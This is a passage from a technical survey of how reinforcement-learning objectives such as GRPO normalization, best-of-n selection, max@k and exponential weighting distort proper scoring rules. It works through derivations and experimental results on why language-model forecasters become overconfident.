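The constant ε could in principle protect honesty, because a group whose spread is much smaller than ε is in effect divided by ε alone. For the Brier score and a tight cluster, setting the average pull to zero gives

q = p + (2p − 1) × (2s/ε) × q(1 − q)

For a belief of 0.7, the reports settle at 0.77 if ε is twice the standard deviation s of the reports, and at 0.94 if ε is a fifth of s. To keep the reports within 0.01 of the belief, ε has to be about 16 times s.

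Usual values of ε are far smaller, and Ye and colleagues used one millionth. An ε that small has no practical effect unless all the reports are identical. Even if 15 responses report 0.70 and one reports 0.71, their Brier scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0014 when the event happens. When all the reports are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

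### Coins with known odds, and genes

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on questions whose true probabilities they knew. They generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories and drew each category's probability uniformly from 0 to 1. Their model was a table of adjustable numbers used to choose one of 99 reports, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The reward was the log score.

With GRPO, the table converged to 0.99 for every category whose true probability was above one half and to 0.01 for every category below it. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's reports closely matched the true probabilities. RLOO and PPO, which don't divide by the group's spread, also produced calibrated reports.

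They then trained Qwen3-4B on the gene task from the first section. The task's outcomes come from experiments in which researchers used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to lower the activity of about 2,000 genes. Each group had four responses. The test questions were about genes the model had not seen in training.

| Training method | ECE, known probabilities | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, known probabilities | Accuracy, gene experiments |
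|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The first number in the table is almost exactly what a complete collapse would produce. True probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5 average 0.25, so a model that reports 0.01 for all of them is off by 0.24 on average. The average error is the same for probabilities between 0.5 and 1 if the model reports 0.99 for all of them.

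Accuracy stayed the same because it depends only on whether each report is above or below one half, and the drift pushes each report further toward the more likely outcome. Monitoring accuracy alone would therefore not reveal the problem. AUROC, which depends on the order of the reports, fell from 0.82 to 0.75 on the known probabilities and from 0.72 to 0.69 on the genes. It fell because most reports were at one of two extremes and no longer distinguished a likely event from a very likely one.

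The gene result shows how GRPO performs late in training. The model's validation reward began to fall early, so an engineer might have stopped the run sooner, but the researchers deliberately evaluated it at the same late step as the other models.

The researchers also ruled out PPO's clipping as the cause of the miscalibration. GRPO uses the same clipping, which limits how far an update can go and slightly biases it. On the known probabilities, they made ten updates per batch with a loose limit of 0.2 and a very tight one of 0.001. With either limit, GRPO's ECE was 0.239 with the division and 0.005 without it.

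Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in simulated advantages based on the Brier score, and hypothesized that GRPO makes reports overconfident under strictly proper scores in general. For tightly clustered reports of a yes-or-no event, the (2p − 1) formula confirms the hypothesis for all smooth rules. The formula doesn't cover events with more than two outcomes.

### More than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues worked out that case. Let p_k be the belief in outcome k, and σ_k the standard deviation of the scores that the model's reports would receive if k happened. In a large group, the average GRPO update points towards a tilted target:

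target for outcome k = [p_k / (σ_k + ε)] / [sum of p_j / (σ_j + ε) over all outcomes j]

The target equals the belief only if all the σ_k are equal. It is sharper than the belief if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. In other cases it can be flatter, or can move probability to an outcome the learner considers unlikely.

For example, suppose a learner believes three outcomes have probabilities 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Half its responses report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and half report (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). With the Brier score summed over the outcomes, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.08 if the first outcome occurs, 0.12 if the second does and 0.02 if the third does. Dividing the beliefs by these numbers and rescaling gives a target of (0.46, 0.20, 0.34). The third outcome's share more than triples, mainly because the responses agree on its probability.

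The target gives the direction of the next update, and it changes as the reports change. The proof also assumes that all the responses in a group are based on the same information. The forecasting system that Ye and colleagues trained could find different news articles for different responses to the same question, so the formula describes those groups only approximately.

They tested whether the distortion matters in such a system. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, four times, using the Brier score and the log score, each with and without the division. The two runs for each score were otherwise the same, including the groups of 16 responses. They evaluated the models on 230 events with two or more possible outcomes, at several dates before each event was decided. An unusable answer received the worst possible score.

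| Training reward | Division by the spread | Brier score | Log score | Unusable forecasts (of 3,188) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Yes | −0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier score | No | −0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log score | Yes | −0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log score | No | −0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

These Brier scores are summed over all options, so they can be as low as −2. Removing the division improved both scores, whichever one the model was trained on. The untrained model had a Brier score of −0.731, so training with the division made the model worse when unusable answers are counted.

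Unusable answers account for roughly half the gap in the first pair. Subtracting their effect leaves averages of about −0.714 and −0.672. The same correction leaves −0.775 and −0.682 in the second pair, so almost all of that gap of about 0.09 comes from the probabilities. Both log-score runs also had a floor at 0.001, so the floor can't explain why they differ.

On forecasts that were usable in both runs of a pair, the models' accuracy did not differ significantly. Most of the worsening in the Brier score came from calibration rather than from how well the forecasts separated different cases. The models trained with the division were more confident and concentrated their probability on fewer options. In these runs the tilt took the form of overconfidence, although the theory allows other forms. Each condition had a single training run, and the reported confidence intervals cover variation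 between questions but not between runs.

### Scores that depend on the rest of the group

The argument that subtracting the mean is harmless assumes that one response's report doesn't affect the other responses' scores. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when it does. Rewards for diversity are the usual example, because they depend on how much a response differs from the others in its group.

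A proper reward can acquire the same property by accident. The reward described in the previous section, correctness minus the probability that the model gave to the sampled option, leads to honest probabilities. If the engineer can't read that probability from the model, they might estimate it as the share of the other responses in the group that chose the same option. This estimate is right on average, but each response that chooses option A now lowers the reward of every other response that chose A. That lowers the group mean, which is subtracted from the response's own reward, so its advantage rises.

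If π is the probability that the model chooses A and G is the group size, the expected pull towards A changes from p − π to p − π(G − 2)/(G − 1), and the corresponding formula holds for the other option. Training settles where the two pulls are equal. For a belief of 0.7, the model chooses A with probability 0.73 in groups of eight and 0.80 in groups of four. In groups of two, the term containing π disappears and the model always chooses A.

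Gao and colleagues derived this settling point in general form and tested it with survey data, training a model to reproduce how people in a given country had answered. They compared the mean-centered version of such a reward with a corrected version, which credits each response with the change it makes to the whole group's reward. With four samples per question, the mean-centered version ended with a squared error of 0.096, against 0.074 for the corrected one. With eight samples the two were about equal, as expected from the formula.

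Adding the division by the standard deviation moves the settling point again, and not always towards greater confidence. In one test a model chose among four options of different quality and received a bonus when the rest of its group chose differently. The researchers calculated how often it would choose the best option after training:

| Group size | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, then divided by the spread | Trained Qwen3.5-9B, with division |
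|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | not run |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 | not run |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

The division spreads the choices out in groups of four and eight and makes almost no difference in groups of three and six. Gao and colleagues found no formula for this pattern and calculated the values numerically, but the two models they trained came within 0.01 of the predictions. The reward here isn't a proper score, so the result isn't direct evidence about calibration. It does show that an engineer can't use the yes-or-no case to predict how the division will affect a different kind of reward.

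### Right-or-wrong rewards for questions with fixed answers

GRPO became popular for mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Dividing scores by their spread has a much milder effect there, multiplying every advantage within a question by the same factor. The correct answer to a math problem doesn't vary by chance, so there is no second outcome that the division could weight differently.

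Dividing rewards by their standard deviation scales the update by a factor that depends on how often the model answers the question correctly. If it answers correctly with probability t, its rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of √(t(1 − t)). Dividing by this multiplies the update by 2 when t is 0.5, by 3.3 when t is 0.1 or 0.9, and by about 10 when t is 0.01 or 0.99. Questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right therefore count more than those in between.

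Liu and colleagues had pointed out this bias in 2025, when they proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec write that Dr. GRPO removes the division for this reason, and that it also removes a response-length adjustment that favors long outputs.

GRPO increases something close to the arcsine of the square root of t, because 2 arcsin(√t) has the slope 1/√(t(1 − t)), the factor introduced by dividing by the standard deviation. Davis and Recht show that the match is exact only when ε is zero and the true mean and standard deviation replace those of the sampled group. A larger ε brings the objective closer to t itself. Dividing by the variance instead would give something close to the log odds, ln(t/(1 − t)).

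The weights matter when a model can only improve on some questions by doing worse on others, and Davis and Recht think the practical effect is hard to predict. They see no reason to prefer any of the transformed objectives to plain t.

Confidence in the model's own answers falls between the two cases. Responses in one group can give different answers, so some can be right and others wrong. In a large group, whether one particular response is right barely changes the standard deviation, so here too the division only reweights questions.

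Reweighting can still distort confidence if the model can't tell the questions apart. Suppose it is right in 90% of its samples on half the questions and in 50% on the other half, and all of them look alike to it. Its honest confidence is 0.7. With a reward of correctness plus the Brier score, and reports close together, the division gives the two kinds of question weights of 3.33 and 2. The best confidence is the weighted average of the two success rates:

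(3.33 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5) / (3.33 + 2) = 0.75

In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer in every sample, so the responses in each group are either all right or all wrong. They then share one outcome, as forecasts of a single event do, and the confidence drifts to 0 or 1.

### Skill scores

Meteorologists encountered a version of this problem with skill scores long before GRPO. A skill score measures how much better a forecast is than a simple reference, such as the long-run frequency of rain. It is calculated by dividing the forecast's loss by the reference's loss and subtracting the result from 1. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that skill scores are in general improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

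Suppose the reference forecast is 0.2 and the engineer divides each squared error by the reference's squared error on the same event. If the event happens, the divisor is 0.8² = 0.64, and if it doesn't, the divisor is 0.2² = 0.04. The same squared error is therefore penalized 16 times as heavily when the event doesn't happen as when it does. A learner that believes the probability is 0.5 now minimizes its expected penalty by reporting about 0.06 (odds of 1 to 16).

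GRPO's division is closely related. When a group's reports cluster tightly around their average m, the standard deviation of their Brier scores is proportional to 1 − m if the event happens and to m if it doesn't. These are the absolute errors of a forecast of m, so GRPO divides by the error of a reference forecast, which is the group's own average report. The distortion grows as that average moves away from one half, so the reports keep drifting, whereas a fixed reference would shift them only once.

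The skill score barely distorts reports if the engineer adds up the losses before dividing. With 100 separate events, each with a belief of 0.5 and the same reference of 0.2, the reference's total loss is about 34.3 if a given event happens and 33.7 if it doesn't. The best report on that event then has odds of 33.7 to 34.3, which is a probability of about 0.496.

### Dividing by the spread of a batch or of earlier batches

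The same remedy is available in training, where an engineer can compute one standard deviation from the centered scores of all the questions in a batch. Because a batch contains many questions, each outcome then has only a small effect on the standard deviation used to divide its own scores.

Suppose a batch has 128 questions, the model's belief is 0.7 on each, and its reports cluster around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under the Brier score, the variance of the scores for one question is 0.0009 if its event happens and 0.0049 if it doesn't, averaging 0.0021 over the batch. Changing one outcome therefore changes the batch's variance by about 1.5% and its standard deviation by about 0.7%. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation moves the best report from 0.700 to 0.702, where it stays, whereas dividing by the standard deviation of each question's own scores would push it towards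 1.

This calculation relies on independent outcomes. If all 128 questions depend on the same election, one result determines every score in the batch, so the batch's spread varies with the outcome just as a group's does. The protection is also weaker in small batches, and a batch with only one question is the same as a group.

Dividing by a running estimate of the spread from earlier batches comes closest to dividing by a constant. The engineer fixes this divisor before scoring the current responses, so it can't depend on the new outcomes as long as they are independent of the earlier ones. The estimate still falls as the reports become more similar, which makes the updates larger. This affects the speed and noise of training but not the best report.

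The running estimate has to cover many questions, even if the aim is for easy and hard questions to contribute equally. Each training question has only one recorded outcome, and training repeats that question on every pass through the data (16 passes in the gene experiments). A separate running spread for each question would therefore reflect how that question turned out, and dividing by it would bring back the distortion.

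| Source of the standard deviation | Does it depend on the outcome being scored? | Best report for a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own group | Strongly | Drifts towards 1 |
| A batch of 128 independent questions | By about 0.7% | About 0.702 |
| Earlier batches of other, independent questions | No | 0.70 |
| The same question in earlier passes | Strongly | Drifts towards 1 |

Training runs by Bereket and Leskovec and by Ye and colleagues compared dividing by the group's spread with not dividing, and both sets of results directly support leaving the division out. The case made here for batch-wide and running estimates rests on calculation instead.

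## What happens when only the best-scoring report is reinforced?

Best-of-n selection, a form of rejection sampling, trains a model without computing advantages. The engineer draws n responses to a question, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the model to imitate it. This suits questions with a fixed right answer, but when the score depends on an uncertain event, it removes a proper score's incentive to report honest probabilities.

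Suppose a learner believes an event has probability 0.6, and its three responses report 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 scores best, and if it doesn't, 0.4 does, so the honest report of 0.6 never wins. The winner is the same under the Brier score, the log score and the improper linear score, because all three rank reports by how close they are to the outcome. A proper score discourages exaggeration through the sizes of gains and losses, but selection depends only on which report scores best, not on the margin.

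### Repeated best-of-n training

Now suppose the engineer repeats the selection, and each round trains the model until its reports have the same distribution as the previous winners. Let F be the share of reports at or below some value. If the event happens, the highest report wins, and it is at or below that value only if all n reports are, which has probability Fⁿ. If the event doesn't happen, the lowest report wins, and it is at or below that value unless all n reports are above it. The next share is therefore

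next F = p Fⁿ + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − F)ⁿ)

This calculation assumes that the draws are independent, that they share one outcome, and that the model can't distinguish between questions with the same belief. It also assumes that each round uses enough new questions that a fraction p of the events happen. Selection can't create reports that the model never gives, so "top" and "bottom" below mean the highest and lowest reports it gives at the start.

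With n = 2, F changes by −(2p − 1)F(1 − F) in each round. If the belief p is above one half, the share of reports below the top keeps shrinking, so all reports move to the top. This happens even at a belief of 0.51, though slowly.

With n = 3, the formula simplifies to F³ + 3(1 − p)F(1 − F). For beliefs p between one third and two thirds, F settles at 2 − 3p. A belief of 0.6 gives F = 0.2 at every value between the lowest and the highest, so 20% of reports end at the lowest value and 80% at the highest. If the model starts with equal shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the share of the honest report, 0.6, falls from 33% to 26%, 19% and 14% in the first three rounds.

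For larger groups, solving the equation numerically gives the share of reports that end at the top:

| Belief | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

For a belief above one half, every report moves to the top if the chance that the event doesn't happen is at most 1/n. Otherwise some reports stay at the bottom, and the share at the top approaches the belief as n grows. If the top is 1 and the bottom is 0, the average report also approaches the belief, but each individual report claims certainty. For a belief of 0.7 and large n, a randomly drawn report has an expected Brier score of about −0.42, twice the loss of an honest report. An engineer who checks only the average of many samples would miss the extra loss.

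Selection can do more damage when the model states confidence in its own answers, because some answers in a group are right and others wrong. Suppose the reward is correctness plus the Brier score, each answer has a 30% chance of being right, and stated confidence is unrelated to correctness within a question. A group of eight contains at least one right answer 94% of the time, and the right answer with the highest confidence is then reinforced. Repeated selection pushes confidence to its maximum, even though the model starts out wrong 70% of the time. Selection also teaches the model to answer correctly more often, but nothing keeps its confidence from rising faster than its accuracy.

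### What have experiments found?

Few experiments test this directly. The closest uses pairs. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, had two models with 14 billion parameters write pairs of differing forecasts for questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They ranked each pair by distance from the outcome and trained on 9,427 pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Control models received random rankings. The test used 2,300 later questions:

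| Model | Training | Average Brier score | Forecasts above −0.05 | Forecasts below −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | None | −0.221 | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| | Random rankings | −0.214 | 20.4% | 6.4% |
| | Ranked by outcome | −0.200 | 35.7% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | None | −0.212 | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| | Random rankings | −0.212 | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| | Ranked by outcome | −0.197 | 32.8% | 8.5% |

The trained models made many more very good forecasts and slightly more very bad ones. A forecast can be very good or very bad only if its probability is well away from one half, so the pattern fits a move towards the extremes. But the average score improved, so the reports did not collapse to 0 and 1. The untrained models may have been too cautious, in which case some of the move corrected that. Calibration error would have helped to separate useful sharpness from overconfidence, but the researchers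 did not report it.

They point out that the Brier score limits overconfidence by penalizing large errors more heavily. Their ranking loses that penalty, because squaring two distances doesn't change which is smaller. DPO's pull towards the original model also gives little protection. If a model with a belief of 0.7 could give only two reports, the DPO loss with their β of 0.1 would be lowest once training had multiplied the odds of the higher report over the lower one by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. The trained models probably stopped far short of this. The researchers also drew the pairs only once, from the original model, so the selection did not compound over rounds.

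*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* later compared DPO with three methods that use the scores directly, including two forms of GRPO. Among the models trained on 10,000 questions, the best calibrated was one trained with ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from the Brier score and doesn't divide by the group's spread. Its ECE was 0.067, against 0.089 for the untrained model. DPO was less well calibrated than ReMax, but it also used a different learning rate and went through the data four times instead of once, so learning from rankings instead of scores may not be the cause.

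In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning and kept only those with a better Brier score than the human crowd's. A forecast beats the crowd's if it is higher when the event happens or lower when it doesn't, so this filter also selects by rank. They warned that this could cause overconfidence, so they discarded forecasts more than 0.15 from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's before training. If the crowd's forecast is 0.7, every training target is then between 0.625 and 0.775.

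Their complete system was well calibrated, and on validation questions most of its remaining error was underconfidence. But the system also averaged in forecasts from a model without this training, so its calibration doesn't show that the two safeguards were enough.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether fine-tuning would make another model misbehave. One version used such a filter, keeping only reasoning whose forecast was on the right side of one half (a squared error below 0.25). This filter treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike, so it doesn't favor the extreme report as best-of-n selection does. Their comparisons include training on the outcomes alone but not training on the Brier score.

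No experiment has yet compared the calibration of two copies of a model, one trained on only the best-scoring responses and the other on the scores of all responses. Only training on all the scores has been tested well so far, in the 2026 training runs by Turtel and colleagues described earlier.

### Paying for the best of k attempts

A training objective can also reward the model for the best of several attempts. For right-or-wrong rewards, this objective is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Max@k generalizes it to graded rewards and is the expected highest reward among the k attempts. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Tang and colleagues first proposed training for pass@k, and Walder and Karkhanis extended it to graded rewards.

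For a question with a fixed right answer, pass@k rises with the probability of success on one attempt, so the same model maximizes both. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training only on successful samples, a closely related method, increases a weighted sum of pass@k for different values of k. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) uses max@k for code, where a computer can test every attempt and keep the best, but nobody can pick the best forecast until the event is decided.

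Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that max@k encourages "hedging the bets". For a yes-or-no question, the perfect hedge is one forecast of 0 and another of 1. One of them is sure to be right, so the best Brier score is always 0, while two honest forecasts of 0.7 have an expected best score of −0.21. A model that writes both forecasts in one response can produce this pair every time.

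Independent attempts can't coordinate in this way, so the model does best by spreading its reports. Improving one attempt's score raises the best score only if that attempt is already the best. If the event happens, this requires the other k − 1 reports to be lower, and if it doesn't, they must be higher. If F is now the share of reports below q, these probabilities are F^(k − 1) and (1 − F)^(k − 1). They act as outcome weights, so by the odds formula every report q that the model uses must satisfy

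q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [F/(1 − F)]^(k − 1)

With two attempts and a belief of 0.5, this gives F = q, so the reports should be spread evenly from 0 to 1. For a belief of 0.7, the best distribution has these shares near the ends:

| Attempts k | Reports below 0.1 | Reports above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 21% |
| 4 | 27% | 39% |
| 8 | 39% | 45% |

As k grows, half the reports move to 0 and half to 1, whatever the learner believes, so the average report approaches 0.5. Best-of-n selection with large groups instead keeps the average report equal to the learner's belief.

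A model trained to the optimum for k = 2 would score better than an honest model on its own objective, but worse when a user asks only once. With a belief of 0.7, the better of its two reports has an expected Brier score of about −0.145, but a single report has −0.29, compared with −0.21 for an honest one. Properness can't prevent this because it only guarantees that honesty maximizes the expected score of a single report. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that max@k, unlike ordinary expected reward, is not linear in the model's distribution over responses. Matrenok and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and code, where the extra variety can be useful, so the prediction about stated probabilities remains untested.

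### Weighting by the exponential of the reward

A gentler form of selection keeps every response and weights it by exp(S/β). Lowering the temperature β gives the best responses a larger share of the weight, and as β approaches zero, only the best-scoring response in the group counts.

Matrenok and colleagues give the standard reason for using exponentials. If training maximizes the reward minus β times the model's divergence from a reference model, the optimal probability of each response is its reference probability times exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Their reward R is fixed once the model has written its response. If the reward instead depends on an uncertain event, R becomes the expected score, and exp(R/β) is still largest for the honest report. This can fail if an engineer exponentiates each realized score before averaging over outcomes.

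With the log score and β = 1, a report's weight is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. This is the linear score, so a report of 1 has the highest expected weight for any belief above one half.

Normalizing the weights can repair this. Suppose the engineer divides each weight by the average weight in a large group of responses to the same question. If m is the group's average report, that divisor is m if the event happens and 1 − m if it doesn't. A report of q then has the average weight

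p × q/m + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − m)

This favors higher reports when the average report, m, is below the belief, p, and lower reports when m is above p. The average therefore settles at p. Every report then has a weight of 1, so the weighting does not make the individual reports converge.

Repeating the update at other temperatures gives these results for a belief of 0.7:

| Temperature β | Best report without normalizing | Outcome with normalizing |
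|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 70% of reports at 1, 30% at 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | Average of 0.70, reports can stay spread out |
| 2 | 0.84 | All reports at 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.72 | All reports at 0.70 |

Before normalizing, a report's weight is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, raised to the power 1/β, where β is the temperature. This function is concave when β is above 1, so a single report does better than a mixture of reports with the same average, and convex when β is below 1, so the mixture does better. Dividing by a group statistic causes the distortion in GRPO, but here it removes the distortion at high temperatures. This result holds only for large groups, because in a small group each report noticeably changes the statistic its weight is divided by.

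### Choosing before the outcome is known

A system that picks one response to show a user has to choose before the outcome is known, so it can only use an estimate of each response's expected score. If the estimate uses the right probability p, the report closest to p has the best expected Brier score. Drawing more responses then helps, because one of them is likely to be closer to p.

Any failure here comes from the estimate. If the estimator puts the probability at 0.8 when the evidence supports 0.7, the system will choose reports near 0.8. If it evaluates each response separately and makes random errors, the winner will tend to be a response that it overrates. It could also assume that each reported probability is correct and estimate the expected score of a report q as −q(1 − q). A report of 0.5 would then get −0.25 and a report of 0.9 would get −0.09, so the most extreme report would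 always win.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Forecasting tournaments that give a prize only to the top scorer can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance, but by reporting more than 0.9 she can raise her chance of winning to 80%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic way of choosing the winner always makes honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery among the n forecasters, in which each one's chance of winning is 1/n, plus 1/n times the difference between her score and the average of the others' scores. The scores must lie between 0 and 1, so one minus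 the squared error works but the unbounded log score does not. A forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with her own score, and she can't affect the other terms, so she does best by reporting her belief.

In training, the engineer would run this lottery among the n responses and reinforce the winner. The equal 1/n chances cancel out on average, leaving weights proportional to each response's advantage in RLOO, so the average update has the same direction as RLOO's and honest reporting stays optimal.

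The lottery gives a noisier signal than the scores themselves. If the learner's belief is 0.7 and the group's reports are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the honest report wins 34.7% of the lotteries and each of the others wins 32.7%. An engineer needs about 6,700 groups for the difference between the win rates of 0.7 and 0.9 to reach two standard errors, but only about 84 when comparing the two reports' Brier scores directly. Larger groups weaken the lottery's signal further, because in a group of n reports, the difference between two reports' chances of winning is the difference between their scores divided by n − 1. An engineer who can use the scores as weights has no reason to run the lottery, but it could be useful in a pipeline that accepts only one response per question.

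Selecting by realized score is much safer when each candidate has made many forecasts, as when an engineer chooses between saved versions of a model. Suppose one version always reports 0.7, another always reports 0.9, and every event has a probability of 0.7. On one event, the overconfident version has the better Brier score 70% of the time. Over 100 independent events, it has the better average score only if more than 80 happen, which has a probability of about 1%.

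## How much of the overconfidence of trained language models do these transforms explain?

Dividing scores by their group's spread explains most of the overconfidence in the experiments that isolate its effect. In Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiments, leaving out the division cut the calibration error by almost 90%. No such comparison exists for most overconfident models. They may have received a distorted reward, but they may also have memorized outcomes, learned from bad labels, or been given questions unlike those in training. Some were overconfident before the training began.

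Comparing a model before and after training doesn't settle the matter, because its accuracy changes too. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and a correctness reward. They measured its confidence both from the probabilities of the tokens it produced and from the number it stated. Besides ECE, they calculated a positive calibration error (PCE), which covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The averages over five benchmarks are:

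| Measure of confidence | Training | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Stated number | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the training made overconfidence worse, citing the rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362. The other three comparisons in the table show an improvement. By their formula, PCE is a part of ECE and can't exceed it, yet the PCE of 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. They must have calculated PCE differently, perhaps by averaging over only the overconfident bins. The model's confidence did rise, but its accuracy rose by more.

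### A matched pair on prediction-market questions

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* also tests the division, by training a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions with the Brier score, once with standard GRPO, which divides by the spread, and once without the division. The model trained with the division wrote in one answer that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Of its forecasts, 39.3% were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% for the model trained without the division.

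The two runs otherwise had the same settings, but the division also changes their effect. Brier scores within a group usually differ by much less than 1, so dividing by their spread makes the advantages larger. Both runs also penalized the model for moving far from its state at the start of each round of updates, and larger advantages weaken this penalty's influence. Part of the gap could therefore come from the model moving further in each round. That can't explain the result of Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, where the reports matched the true probabilities almost exactly without the division.

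### What do teams that train forecasters do?

Several teams have published their methods for training forecasting models. They reward the Brier score, and most say that they leave out the division.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* added 100,000 generated questions to its 10,000 from Polymarket and penalized gibberish, which had appeared in the run without the division. The trained model had an ECE of 0.054 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model, 0.093 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.043 for Polymarket's own prices. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance on that many questions with ten equal-sized bins, so little measurable miscalibration remained.

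Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a version of Qwen3-8B called OpenForecaster. The model answers questions that have no list of options, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine, and gives the probability that its answer is right. They compared three rewards: correctness alone, correctness plus the Brier score as Damani and colleagues use it, and the second reward plus another point for a correct answer.

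Training on correctness alone gave a negative average on the second of these rewards, which is worse than the 0 a model would get by always stating a confidence of 0. A model that is right a fraction a of the time and always states a confidence q averages 2aq − q², which is negative when q is more than twice a.

The second reward improved calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Under that reward, an honest guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.05² = 0.0025, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Adding an extra point for a correct answer raises the expected reward to 0.0525. "Unknown" answers then fell to about 4% of samples, and accuracy improved while the Brier score stayed level. Honest confidence is optimal under both rewards, so checking only that they are proper would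 not have revealed this difference.

In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic describe training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded. The model's score on Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. This is equivalent to a rise in average log score from about −0.43 to −0.38, in natural logarithms. They did not report how much of the improvement came from calibration and how much from telling likely events from unlikely ones.

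Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a recipe for users of the company's training service, with results for two newer models.

| Source | Model | Training questions | Passes | Division by the spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 110,000 | 1 | No | ECE from 0.089 to 0.054 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 54,000 | 5 | No | Calibration curves closer to ideal |
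| Thinking Machines, with Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | Not stated | No | Log score from −0.43 to −0.38 |
| Thinking Machines, recipe | Qwen3.8-27B | 1,024 | 2 | Not stated | Brier score from −0.200 to −0.171 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 2 | Not stated | Brier score from −0.205 to −0.153 |

These results show that forecasters trained on a proper score without the division can improve, and in some cases become well calibrated, but not how overconfident the same models would have been with the division.

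### Memorized outcomes

An event with a probability of 0.7 has only one recorded outcome. If training repeats the question, a model that recognizes it can score best by reporting that outcome with certainty. It may then give extreme reports on new questions too. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* reports that repeated passes caused severe overfitting, though it gives no figures, and it therefore uses each question only once. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) suggests that such training could also teach a model to write reasons that fit the known result instead of weighing the evidence available beforehand.

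Repeating the training questions did not hurt other runs. Chandak and colleagues made five passes and still improved calibration on later questions. In the Thinking Machines recipe, both models had slightly better validation scores after the second pass than after the first, but the scores varied by a similar amount between checkpoints. Bereket and Leskovec's gene models were trained on each question 16 times, and those trained without the division were well calibrated on new genes.

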